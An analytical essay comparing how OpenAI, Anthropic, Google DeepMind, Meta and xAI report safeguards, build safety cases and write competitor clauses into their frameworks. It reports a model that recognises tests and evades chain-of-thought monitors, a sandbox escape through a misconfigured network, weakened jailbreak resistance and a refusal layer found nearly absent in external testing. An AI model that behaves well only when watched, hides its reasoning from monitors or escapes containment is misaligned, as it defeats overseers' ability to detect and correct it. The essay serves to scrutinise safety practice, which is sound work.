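The framework contains no passing scores. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports the general direction on misuse but finds it very unclear what level of assurance would be sufficient. It also raises concerns about some of the ideas for dealing with misaligned models, and argues that nobody can judge a company's security from principles this general. I think most of this criticism is fair, since a jailbreak that takes an expert a day and one that takes a year both count as "success per resources". OpenAI says in its defence that its lists are illustrative and that many of the techniques need more research. That explains why the framework has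 no numbers, but OpenAI could still publish the passing score it had set for each release.

OpenAI's framework also does not require a new Safeguards Report when an existing one already addresses the risks of a deployment, and OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards or tests. Reusing a report saves a lot of work, but it assumes that the safeguards will work as well on the new model as they did on the old one.

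### What the public sees

OpenAI publishes a system card with each major model, covering much more than severe risks. The preparedness chapter of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins on page 71, after chapters on subjects such as health advice, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and alignment. Some of this earlier material also concerns safeguards, including tests of jailbreaks and of whether the model respects restrictions.

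OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, is structured more like the two internal reports. It has one part on capabilities in the tracked categories and another on safeguards, which includes its own account of the threats.

For major deployments, OpenAI's framework commits the company to publishing the scope of its tests, the results for each tracked category and the reasons for its decision. If the model is above the High threshold, OpenAI will add information about the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. If OpenAI loosened its safeguards because of a rival's model, it would also have to acknowledge that publicly. These commitments are weaker than the plan described in The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, which reported in 2025 that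 OpenAI would release the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports themselves with each launch. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also promises the company's "findings", which could be much shorter than the reports behind them.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because the most convincing evidence about a filter is a list of the attacks that got past it, and attackers could use that list. But without giving attackers much help, OpenAI could publish how many attacks it tried, what kinds they were, and how many succeeded. This is also the information readers most need to judge whether several safeguards together are as strong as they seem.

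### When two filters fail together

Suppose a company has two filters. The first misses 5% of harmful requests and the second misses 10%. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the first filter lets 50 through. If the filters fail independently, the second misses 10% of those 50, so 5 requests get past both, a combined miss rate of 0.5%.

But the second filter misses 100 of the 1,000 requests, and these could include all 50 that the first one misses. The combined miss rate would then be 5%, and the second filter would add nothing. The company would have the same two test results in both cases, even though ten times as many harmful requests get through in this one.

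To know which case it is in, the company needs the share of the first filter's misses that the second filter also misses. If that share is 40%, for example, the combined miss rate is 5% × 40% = 2%. Testing each filter separately does not provide this share, so the company has to run the second filter on the requests that got past the first, or attack the whole system at once.

I expect real filters to fall somewhere between the two extremes. Two classifiers trained on similar examples will probably both struggle with a request in an invented code. Attackers make this worse because once they find a trick that works on both filters, they will keep using it.

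The number of tests matters too. A system that missed 5% of harmful requests would pass 60 independent tests in a row less than 5% of the time, so 60 straight passes are decent evidence that its true miss rate is below 5%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, the company would need about 600 straight passes, and 600 rewordings of one question would be much weaker evidence than 600 different attacks.

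A good Safeguards Report would therefore include results for each layer alone and for all of them together, the number and variety of attacks, and how skilled the attackers were. Describing the safeguards as "defence in depth" is not a substitute for these details. OpenAI says it checks at each stage whether its combined protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access, which is the right thing to check.

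### Reading OpenAI's evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for biological and chemical capabilities, so before release the model needed safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk. An outside test lets readers fully trace one part of OpenAI's claim to have met this requirement. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the biosecurity organisation examined the model before its November 17 release.

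The threat here is a person who asks the model to help evade screening, presumably the checks that DNA suppliers run to catch orders for dangerous sequences. OpenAI's model should refuse the request, and separate classifiers should catch it if the model does not.

SecureBio tested three versions of the same OpenAI model with different safeguards switched on. One had all the production safeguards, and another lacked the biological classifiers. The third, which OpenAI never released, had neither layer of safeguards, which let SecureBio see what the model could do. SecureBio found the model highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump.

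With all the safeguards on, the model refused the screening task throughout the assessment. But an early version rarely refused with the classifiers off, which means the classifiers were responsible for nearly all the refusals. If SecureBio had tested only the version with all the safeguards on, it might well have concluded that both layers worked.

SecureBio's summary does not quantify "rarely". Suppose the model refused one harmful request in ten, and the classifiers missed 5%. Even if the two failed independently, 4.5% of harmful requests would get through, only slightly fewer than the 5% with the classifiers alone.

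SecureBio got access on October 26 and delivered its preliminary findings four days later. On November 6, OpenAI sent it updated versions, and the version without classifiers now refused every request on the task. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before release, and published its summary on December 2, fifteen days after the release.

The final result supports OpenAI's conclusion that the model had two working layers against this kind of request. But it is weaker evidence than the original failure because OpenAI knew what SecureBio had tested. A narrow fix could have passed the same benchmark and failed on a slightly different task, so a fresh set of requests would have been a better check.

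The episode also shows the danger of reusing old evidence. Earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused such requests with the classifiers off. If OpenAI had assumed that GPT-6.2 Astra would too, it would have relied on a safeguard that barely existed. SecureBio, an outside group, found the problem in only four days, and I don't know whether OpenAI would have found it otherwise.

In a related passage of the system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledges that its new models' resistance to jailbreaks got worse and that it then adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz welcomes the plain reporting but considers the problem only partly fixed.

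The evidence on misalignment is more troubling. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was in a test, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting). OpenAI's framework treats value alignment and system oversight as separate safeguards, but they could easily fail together. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the alignment evidence looks better than it is. If it can also hide its reasoning, the monitor may miss the same behaviour that the tests missed.

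Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI does not seem to have a plan to fix this, and that chain-of-thought monitoring may soon have little value where it matters most. He accepts that monitors that see the model's actions as well as its reasoning can, for now, catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. The most useful number for this threat would be how often the monitors catch a model that also passes the alignment tests.

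### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic introduced Capability and Safeguard Reports in October 2024, half a year before OpenAI adopted the idea. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its two reports parallel Anthropic's. Anthropic required safeguards to match an AI Safety Level (ASL), a fixed set of protections for models of a given capability. It published a Safeguards Report on its ASL-3 protections when it activated them in May 2025.

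In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this arrangement with Risk Reports. In the announcement, it describes the May 2025 document as a "proto-Risk Report" that had helped the company understand the risks and explain them to the public. It says the old structure no longer worked well because its models had begun to pass most of the quick biology tests. Anthropic could therefore not argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended.

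A Risk Report has to explain how the models' capabilities, the threats and the protections fit together, and assess the overall level of risk. A report that mainly establishes whether a model has crossed a threshold is not much use in this situation. The Risk Report also has to cover gaps between what Anthropic does and what it recommends to the whole industry. This requirement is useful because it gives Anthropic a regular occasion to admit, for example, that its security is below the level it considers necessary.

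| | OpenAI, Safeguards Report | Anthropic, Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those in a deployment whose risks no existing report addresses | All publicly deployed models and some internal ones |
| Timing | Before the deployment, or during development for Critical models | Every three to six months |
| Main conclusion | Whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | How great the overall risk is, and whether the benefits justify it |
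| Employee access | A summary of results and recommendations on request, with limits | The full report, for at least 200 employees |
| Public version | Information in the system card, with redactions or summaries | The report itself, with redactions |

On this schedule, the report after August's is due between November 2026 and February 2027. A company can release several models between reports, so the policy also calls for analyses of single models. One is due when the company releases a significantly more capable model, and another within 30 days of finding that an internal model is significantly riskier than any already analysed in public.

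That last comparison is with models already analysed in public, not just the previous model, so small increases in risk add up until an analysis is due. Anthropic still decides what "significantly" means.

Anthropic says it will keep redactions to a minimum, and may make them for legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety or privacy. These reasons are broader than the two examples OpenAI gives. But because Anthropic removes parts of a full document, readers should be able to tell that something is missing, which they can't do with a summary. When the policy calls for outside reviewers, they see a version with few or no redactions.

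### Reading Anthropic's claim about automated research

The two Risk Reports of 2026 rated the danger of runaway automated research as very low in February and low in August.

Unlike the biology case, this argument mostly lacks a safeguard. In February, it depended more on the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. OpenAI would call this a claim about lack of capability. Anthropic planned an AI-searched log of development work as a safeguard, but the log was still a goal in its roadmap.

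The main evidence was the survey of 16 staff members. Even if all 16 had said that the model could not replace an entry-level colleague, and they were a random sample of a large research staff, up to about 17% of the staff could still disagree, at the 95% confidence level. Those who disagreed might be the ones who had found the best ways to use the model, so their opinion could deserve more weight than their share of the staff.

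By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests were saturated too, and it had raised the rating from "very low" to "low". That was an honest response to weaker evidence, but these labels are hard to compare with anything. A reader can tell that the risk went up, but not whether it rose by a tenth or tenfold.

In the biology case, OpenAI could strengthen a safeguard when a test exposed a weakness. A claim that a model lacks a capability can't be fixed this way, because it will eventually become false if models keep improving. Anthropic will then need evidence that its records and monitors work, and it would be better to collect that evidence beforehand. It could also ask a larger group the same survey question for every report and say in advance which answer would change the rating.

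### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent is the safety case that version 3.0 of its framework requires. The company also prepares a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, which compares policies from 2025, quotes Google DeepMind as saying that its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council might approve such a plan. Approval shows that somebody senior looked at the problem, but outsiders need the reasoning to judge whether the plan was right. They depend on the company to include that reasoning in its model cards, its version of system cards.

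In version 1.1 of Meta's framework, the equivalent of a safeguards report was a finding that Meta had reduced a model's risk from high to moderate. Because the framework's thresholds were based on outcomes, Meta would at least have had to think through the paths to harm before making that finding.

xAI also publishes model cards, and its August 2025 framework sets two numbers that a reader can look for. The limit of 1 in 20 answers to restricted queries would fit into a Safeguards Report as one piece of evidence for robustness. It is much more precise than anything in OpenAI's framework, but it covers just one path. A model could meet the limit easily and still have no protection against a customer who opens fifty accounts.

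### Safety cases

A safety case brings the threats, safeguards and evidence together in one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that they pose no unacceptable risk.

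The two filters show how this differs from a list of safeguards. The main claim might be that fewer than 1 in 100 harmful requests get through. It would depend on three smaller claims, each needing its own evidence: that the first filter misses 5%, that the second misses 10%, and that their failures are close to independent. If someone showed that both filters fail on requests in the same invented code, the third claim would no longer hold, and neither would the main claim. A list of safeguards would not reflect this problem, because each filter's score would stay the same.

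According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic's earlier policy required something similar for misalignment, an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how Anthropic has reduced them to acceptable levels. A Risk Report can make the same kind of argument, but it can also conclude that the risk is worth taking.

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would apply the idea much earlier, during training. OpenAI presented it as a set of initial guidelines that it expected to change. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the argument has to cover three parts of the system:

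- Alignment training: staff and AI agents look for flawed training tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
- Containment: the company secures both the sandbox and the research systems around it, attacks them continually, and keeps records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter.
- Monitoring: monitors catch known kinds of misbehaviour at a high rate, and training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

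Another staff member then looks for holes in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. People are usually better at finding holes in someone else's argument than in their own, so this is an improvement on the Safeguards Report, whose writers are supposed to disclose its limitations themselves.

Next, the case goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. 卜 reports that each of them can veto the run. The Safety Advisory Group can only advise on a release, so on paper OpenAI's head of safety has more power to stop a training run than to stop the release of the finished model. Everyone with a veto still works for OpenAI, but a requirement for unanimous approval is harder to get around than a requirement to seek advice.

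The guidelines also cover evidence that goes out of date. If someone finds a new security flaw that could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI should immediately activate a plan to pause every affected run. One flaw can affect many runs because their safety cases may all depend on the same firewall. In the September 20 escape, for example, any other run behind the same misconfigured network could have had the same hole.

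Board oversight bodies and auditors should get enough access to check the safety case. The leaders responsible for a run are accountable for both the argument and the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. After a serious incident, OpenAI should publish its findings and notify affected third parties as soon as possible. The guidelines, as described, do not require OpenAI to publish the safety case.

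OpenAI was already putting the guidelines into practice in September. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that full implementation would put the company far ahead of current practice, though he doesn't know whether it would be enough. I share that uncertainty, because a safety case can only address failures that its writers or the dissenter thought of. Aviation engineers can learn which assumptions fail from decades of crashes, while AI developers have had a few incidents since the summer and are still changing the systems involved.

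## Clauses that depend on what competitors do

A Safeguards Report compares a company's protections with a standard the company has set for itself. A competitor clause changes that standard in response to what another company does. The standard can fall if a rival has already made the world more dangerous, or rise if a rival has found a better way to reduce the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic have the most explicit clauses. OpenAI's permits weaker safeguards, while Anthropic's appendix on competitors lists when Anthropic must do more.

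The table sets out the terms in version 2 of OpenAI's framework and version 3.4 of Anthropic's.

| Clause | Trigger | What follows | Who approves | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, marginal risk | OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its required safeguards in that category, if overall risk does not meaningfully rise and it stays more protective than the rival | Nobody named in the clause | The adjustment, and information showing that OpenAI is still more protective |
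| Anthropic, in the lead | Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Anthropic must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
| Anthropic, competitors with strong safety | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Anthropic must match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it can | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
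| Anthropic, a better mitigation | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better measure, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
| Anthropic, marginal risk in a Risk Report | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risk from others | Anthropic may go ahead | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the argument plays a major role | Four further analyses |

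### OpenAI's permission to loosen

OpenAI reasons that a rival's unprotected model would raise the danger for everyone and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. In that case, OpenAI may adjust its requirements, but only in the category of risk concerned, so a rival's unsafe biology model would not justify weakening protections against hacking.

OpenAI's April 2025 announcement describes a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, while the framework also covers a rival that has only developed one. The difference is probably small in practice, since OpenAI could confirm little about the safeguards on a model that nobody outside the rival company has used.

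OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than those of "the other AI developer", meaning the one whose conduct triggered the clause. If that developer has no safeguards, almost any filter would satisfy this condition, even if every other company has excellent safeguards. Only the limit on overall risk would then meaningfully constrain OpenAI.

OpenAI's framework requires that the overall risk not "meaningfully" increase if OpenAI loosens its safeguards, but it gives no figure or method for deciding what counts as meaningful. Suppose 1,000 people want help with a biological weapon. Of these, 600 can get it from a rival's unprotected model, and the other 400 lack the skill to run that model and can only try ChatGPT. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of the 400, 4 of them get help, for a total of 604. If OpenAI loosens them to stop only 90%, 40 get help, for a total of 640. OpenAI would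 still be far more protective than its rival, and the total would have risen by only 6%, but 36 more people would have help with a weapon.

The clause also doesn't specify who must approve an adjustment. The ordinary procedure presumably applies, which leaves the decision to OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI might reasonably have required more than its leadership's approval to weaken a promise because of a competitor.

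OpenAI's framework also lets competitors influence a decision in a less visible way. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards on any new model are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models, including any public evidence of how those companies protect them. This is part of the normal review, and the clause's conditions don't apply to it. The group could therefore accept safeguards it would have rejected a year earlier, because similar models are now available elsewhere, without anyone formally adjusting a requirement. The more natural reading is that a real reduction in the required safeguards has to go through the clause, since its conditions would otherwise be pointless. But the text doesn't settle this, and an outsider could detect the change only from the published reasons for a release.

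The clause covers Critical systems as well as High ones, so it may affect the requirement that OpenAI halt development at Critical. That halt ends only once OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards. If a rival acts recklessly, the clause seems to let OpenAI specify an easier standard than it otherwise would, but not resume development without specifying one. OpenAI is rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported in August 2026, and could clarify this.

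### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy (2023) already included an exception for rivals. The company wrote that it could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments.

A footnote in version 2 of Anthropic's policy (October 2024) contained a broader exception. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.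 OpenAI adopted a similar clause six months later, but Anthropic's did not include a promise to stay safer than the other developer.

The exception was narrow compared with the general rule. In version 2, Anthropic still committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. If they were not ready, it had to wait, whatever its competitors were doing.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that rule. It turned the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and required Anthropic to delay only in specific situations described in an appendix. Anthropic no longer has to justify an exception to proceed. Instead, anyone who wants it to stop has to show that one of those situations applies.

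Anthropic gives three reasons for the change in its announcement. The first is a "zone of ambiguity", in which tests cannot settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic had taken precautions in such cases, but its uncertainty was a weak argument for persuading other companies or governments to act. Second, the US political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the company might be unable to meet the requirements for its most dangerous future models on its own. It cites RAND's finding that the highest level of protection for model weights, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

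Anthropic could have defined the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected this because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It deserves credit for that, because openly weakening a promise is better than quietly redefining it to require little.

The reasons do not all support the same change, however. In the policy, Anthropic justifies the rewrite mainly by competition. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. RAND's finding does not depend on what competitors do, because a level of security that no company can reach remains unreachable even if every rival agrees to aim for it. Under the old policy, this would have meant a pause until governments helped, while under the new one it can mean going ahead with the security that exists.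 Anthropic also conceded that it gave up the commitment before the situation it feared, in which it would be pausing while less careful rivals moved forward, had occurred, writing that this had "not yet arisen".

Critics have repeatedly brought up the decision. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed it among the reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for. Calvin said that version 3 abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about the risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying Mythos. His examples do not really conflict with Calvin's complaint, because they are things Anthropic chose to do, and Calvin was objecting to what it has promised to do. The same difference came up when Anthropic withheld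 Mythos Preview without any rule requiring it.

Version 3.1 softened the change slightly in April. Anthropic clarified that it may pause even where the appendix does not require it.

### When Anthropic still has to delay

Appendix A of version 3.4 contains two duties to delay. One applies when Anthropic is clearly ahead, and the other when all its close competitors are demonstrably careful. In both cases, a pause puts Anthropic at little disadvantage, either because no rival is close enough to overtake it or because its rivals bear similar burdens.

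Anthropic's duty to delay when it is the leader is harder to trigger than to end. The duty starts only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and it ends once the company no longer believes its lead is significant. Uncertainty about rivals therefore makes a delay less likely to start and easier to end.

Delaying also shrinks the lead that the duty to delay depends on. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead, its rivals continue at the same pace, and it considers three months a significant lead. After a pause of about five months, the duty would end, and Anthropic could resume even if it still had no strong argument that the risk was contained.

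Under the clause that depends on careful competitors, Anthropic has to match or exceed its rivals' "overall risk reduction posture", as far as it can tell. This compares whole programmes, so Anthropic may be weaker than a rival on security if it is stronger on something else. The clause about a better mitigation covers individual measures. If Google DeepMind found a much more reliable way to block jailbreaks, and Anthropic could copy it at a similar cost, Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to do so. Of the three clauses, only this one does not require a "highly capable" model, so it can apply to an ordinary chatbot. It is also the only one that can raise Anthropic's standards while careless rivals are close behind.

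#### What counts as highly capable

A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. A model that could help design a pandemic weapon but did not speed up AI research would not qualify, so neither duty to delay would apply to it, no matter how far ahead of its competitors Anthropic was.

Both duties were therefore hypothetical until November 2026. On November 10, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its stock-market listing to say it had determined that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company relied on forecasts for later models and on the overall pace of its work, not on the performance of any model it already had. One day earlier, Anthropic had written in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

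Both statements can be true because the threshold has two parts, one about a model that could replace Anthropic's research staff and the other about how fast AI is progressing. The definition of "highly capable" applies to a model, so Anthropic can meet the threshold because its research is accelerating and still say that none of its current models is highly capable. But the duty for a leader also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", and a determination based on expected models fits those words fairly well. If it does fit, whether the duty applies now depends on the evidence about competitors.

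That evidence will be hard to get. Anthropic has struggled to judge its own position, even with full access to its own data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR's calculation, applied to the private figures, gave an acceleration of 1.97 times, just under the required doubling, and most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Anthropic has much less information about the rate of progress inside OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory, so it would have to guess whether one of them will "soon" reach the same point.

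### One weak rival is enough

Anthropic has a duty to delay if no competitor is close, or if competitors are close and all of them can make a strong argument for safety. Neither condition is met in the most likely situation, in which at least one close competitor cannot make such an argument.

Suppose Anthropic and three competitors are all about to develop models that can automate AI research. Two of the competitors have excellent safeguards and the third has almost none. Anthropic is not clearly ahead, so the duty for a leader does not apply. The other duty does not apply either, because the third company's safeguards are so weak. Anthropic may therefore have weaker safeguards than the two careful companies without having to delay. It might still have to try to copy a measure from one of them, but it could continue training and releasing models in the meantime.

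The duty becomes less likely to apply as the number of nearby competitors grows. In an invented example where each competitor independently has an 80% chance of showing that it is safe, the chance that all of them can is 80% with one competitor, 64% with two and about 41% with four. Real companies influence each other, so their chances are not independent, but even with a few competitors, at least one is likely to fail to show that it is safe.

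Anthropic's duty applies only if it has "strong evidence" that its competitors can argue for their safety, so a competitor that protects its models well but publishes nothing about it would lift the duty, just as one with weak safeguards would. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether a situation applies, and it hopes that such commitments will encourage developers to demonstrate their safety publicly. They might encourage a developer that wants Anthropic to slow down, but one that is content for the race to continue would have no reason to publish.

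techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* puts the objection more bluntly. It recalls a separate, earlier Anthropic promise to slow down only if every rival did the same, which the blogger had called "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That criticism is too strong for Appendix A, because a law could force every American developer to make a safety case, and the appendix counts only developers that have highly capable models or are about to. But the criticism is right about the incentive, because the least careful company in that group determines whether the duty applies to Anthropic.

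The appendix does not define "competitor" or "soon". Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei estimates only a few months often separate the leading US companies, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If "soon" means within a year, by these figures Anthropic has several competitors in two countries, and every one of them would have to make a strong argument for safety. If it means within three months, Anthropic might sometimes count as the leader.

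Anthropic could close most of the gap with a small change, by promising to match the safest close competitor, or the average one, whatever the worst one did. This would be stricter than the present text, and Anthropic might reply that it would still fall behind the careless company. But it would prevent one bad actor from releasing everyone else from their commitments.

### When marginal risk carries the decision

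If neither duty applies, Anthropic may go ahead with a dangerous model, but it has to explain itself in a Risk Report. Additional requirements apply when Anthropic determines that the absolute risk imposed by the whole industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly by a marginal risk analysis. The policy defines this as an argument that Anthropic's own risks are relatively lower in view of those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic must then address four more subjects:

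- how its present and future models, and its safeguards, compare with those of relevant competitors;
- what part these comparisons played in its assessment of the risk;
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its existing models available or advancing the frontier, including benefits to safety research and policy;
- what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation, including its dealings with policymakers and other developers.

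In a footnote to version 2, Anthropic promised to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. It now promises only to report what it did, so a report that described very little lobbying would comply.

These requirements depend on two judgements by Anthropic. If it concludes that the industry's risk is only moderate, it does not have to address the four subjects. The stricter approval rule, under which the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report, applies only if marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision. If marginal risk plays a minor role, Anthropic must still make the disclosures, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. That officer also interprets the policy, and so can help decide whether the final say passes to the board and the Trust.

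Even so, these procedural protections are stronger than OpenAI's, because two bodies outside management have to agree and OpenAI's clause has no equivalent. It is less certain how independent those bodies are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. OpenAI's clause is stricter in substance, because OpenAI has to find that overall risk will not meaningfully rise and has to stay safer than the rival, while Anthropic has to do neither.

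Anthropic also promises to maintain or improve its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what others do, and nothing in Appendix A allows it to weaken them because a competitor has weakened its own. OpenAI could therefore lower its required safeguards for biology in response to a careless competitor, but Anthropic would have to amend its policy first.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and the others

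The leading developers all have competitor clauses only if the term is defined loosely, because the remaining companies' texts differ a good deal in kind.

In version 2.0 of its framework (February 2025), Google DeepMind argued that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless every developer of comparably dangerous models applies them. It therefore presented them as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This reservation is broader than OpenAI's. It doesn't specify a condition that outsiders could check, commit the company to announcing a change, or set a minimum level of protection. The argument is strongest for security, since a thief who cannot steal one company's model can steal another's. It is weakest for safeguards against a company's own misaligned model, because those would protect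 the company's systems whatever its rivals did. The wording is two updates older than version 3.1, so it is better evidence of the company's past reasoning than of its current terms.

Meta's version 1.1 included the word "uniquely" in its definition of a critical risk, so a rival's public model could mean that Meta's own no longer counted as critical. Meta would not have had to invoke an exception, confirm that the rival lacked safeguards or tell the public, because the requirement would never have applied. The order of release would also matter, since the second company to reach a dangerous capability would face a weaker rule than the first, even for an identical model.

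Amazon and Microsoft compare models with existing tools. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) sets its threshold for weapons at material uplift beyond other publicly available research or existing tools, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) considers how much a model adds to available tools and information, including models with public weights. A competitor's release can raise both baselines, making it harder for the next model to count as dangerous. These baselines work like Meta's test but move gradually. OpenAI's biology baseline is fixed at 2021 and Anthropic's at 2023, and xAI's two numerical limits of August 2025 are also fixed.

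Two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have detailed clauses. Google DeepMind has had a general reservation, and Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have had definitions under which a rival's model can be relevant without any formal step. Most of Anthropic's appendix can only tighten its requirements, which the company loosened when it removed the general rule. The common summary is therefore also misleading in suggesting that all the clauses loosen requirements.

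### Three cases

The table applies the frameworks to three cases. In each, the developer has a model dangerous enough to cross the developer's own threshold. "Unsafeguarded" means a rival runs a model on its own servers with hardly any filters. "Open-weight" means anyone can download the model, remove its refusals and run it privately. The Google DeepMind column uses the February 2025 text, and the Meta column uses version 1.1.

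| Case | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival releases an unsafeguarded model | May loosen in that category after confirming the facts, with public acknowledgement, if overall risk does not meaningfully rise and it stays more protective | Biological safeguards stay. For automated research, no duty to delay; marginal-risk disclosures may apply | Adoption of some safeguards may depend on the industry's practice | Its own model may no longer enable the harm "uniquely", so it may not be critical |
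| An open-weight model matches the capability | The same, but almost any safeguard is more protective, so only the test of overall risk constrains it | The same as above, and harder to reverse | The same as above | The same as above, with a stronger case that the harm is no longer unique |
| The developer is clearly ahead | The clause is unavailable, and the ordinary requirements apply | For automated research, a duty to delay until it has a strong argument or loses its significant lead. For biology, no such duty | The ordinary requirements apply | The strictest reading applies, since only its model enables the harm |

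Open-weight releases are the hardest case for a clause that depends on rivals being able to reverse their decisions. If a rival adds filters to a model on its own servers, this should raise OpenAI's standard again, because OpenAI's clause requires it to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. But nobody can recall downloaded weights, and the clause has no expiry date and no requirement to review an adjustment, so OpenAI's lower standard could become permanent.

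OpenAI would still have reasons to hesitate before relaxing its safeguards. An open-weight model with the same rating may be harder to use than ChatGPT or may need expensive computers, and OpenAI's safeguards still stop people who cannot run that model themselves. Relaxing those safeguards could therefore fail the test of overall risk, even though the capability is public.

In Anthropic's column for automated research, the company's obligations are greatest when it is alone at the frontier and least when a reckless rival is there too. Anthropic would defend this by arguing that a pause achieves something in the first case and perhaps nothing in the second. But the danger to the public could easily be higher in the second case.

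### Whether anyone has used a clause

No developer appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause as of early December 2026. This absence is more informative for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because OpenAI's clause requires it to acknowledge an adjustment publicly. Anthropic's appendix has no such requirement, so the company could delay a model because it believed it was in the lead and never say which commitment it was following.

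OpenAI's clause allows it to loosen its requirements in response to a rival's weaker safeguards, but its main announcements this year have been about tightening them. In its August post on pacing development, OpenAI attributed its stronger safeguards to the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical rating. In November, it wrote that its newer requirements slow down releases.

Anthropic's latest decisions are harder to classify. On November 30, Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Mathur reports that Anthropic also moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, so that it could better protect its weights and improve the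 model's alignment. More than 100 additional employees are moving to safety work. Amodei described the delay as proactive and said no incident had prompted it.

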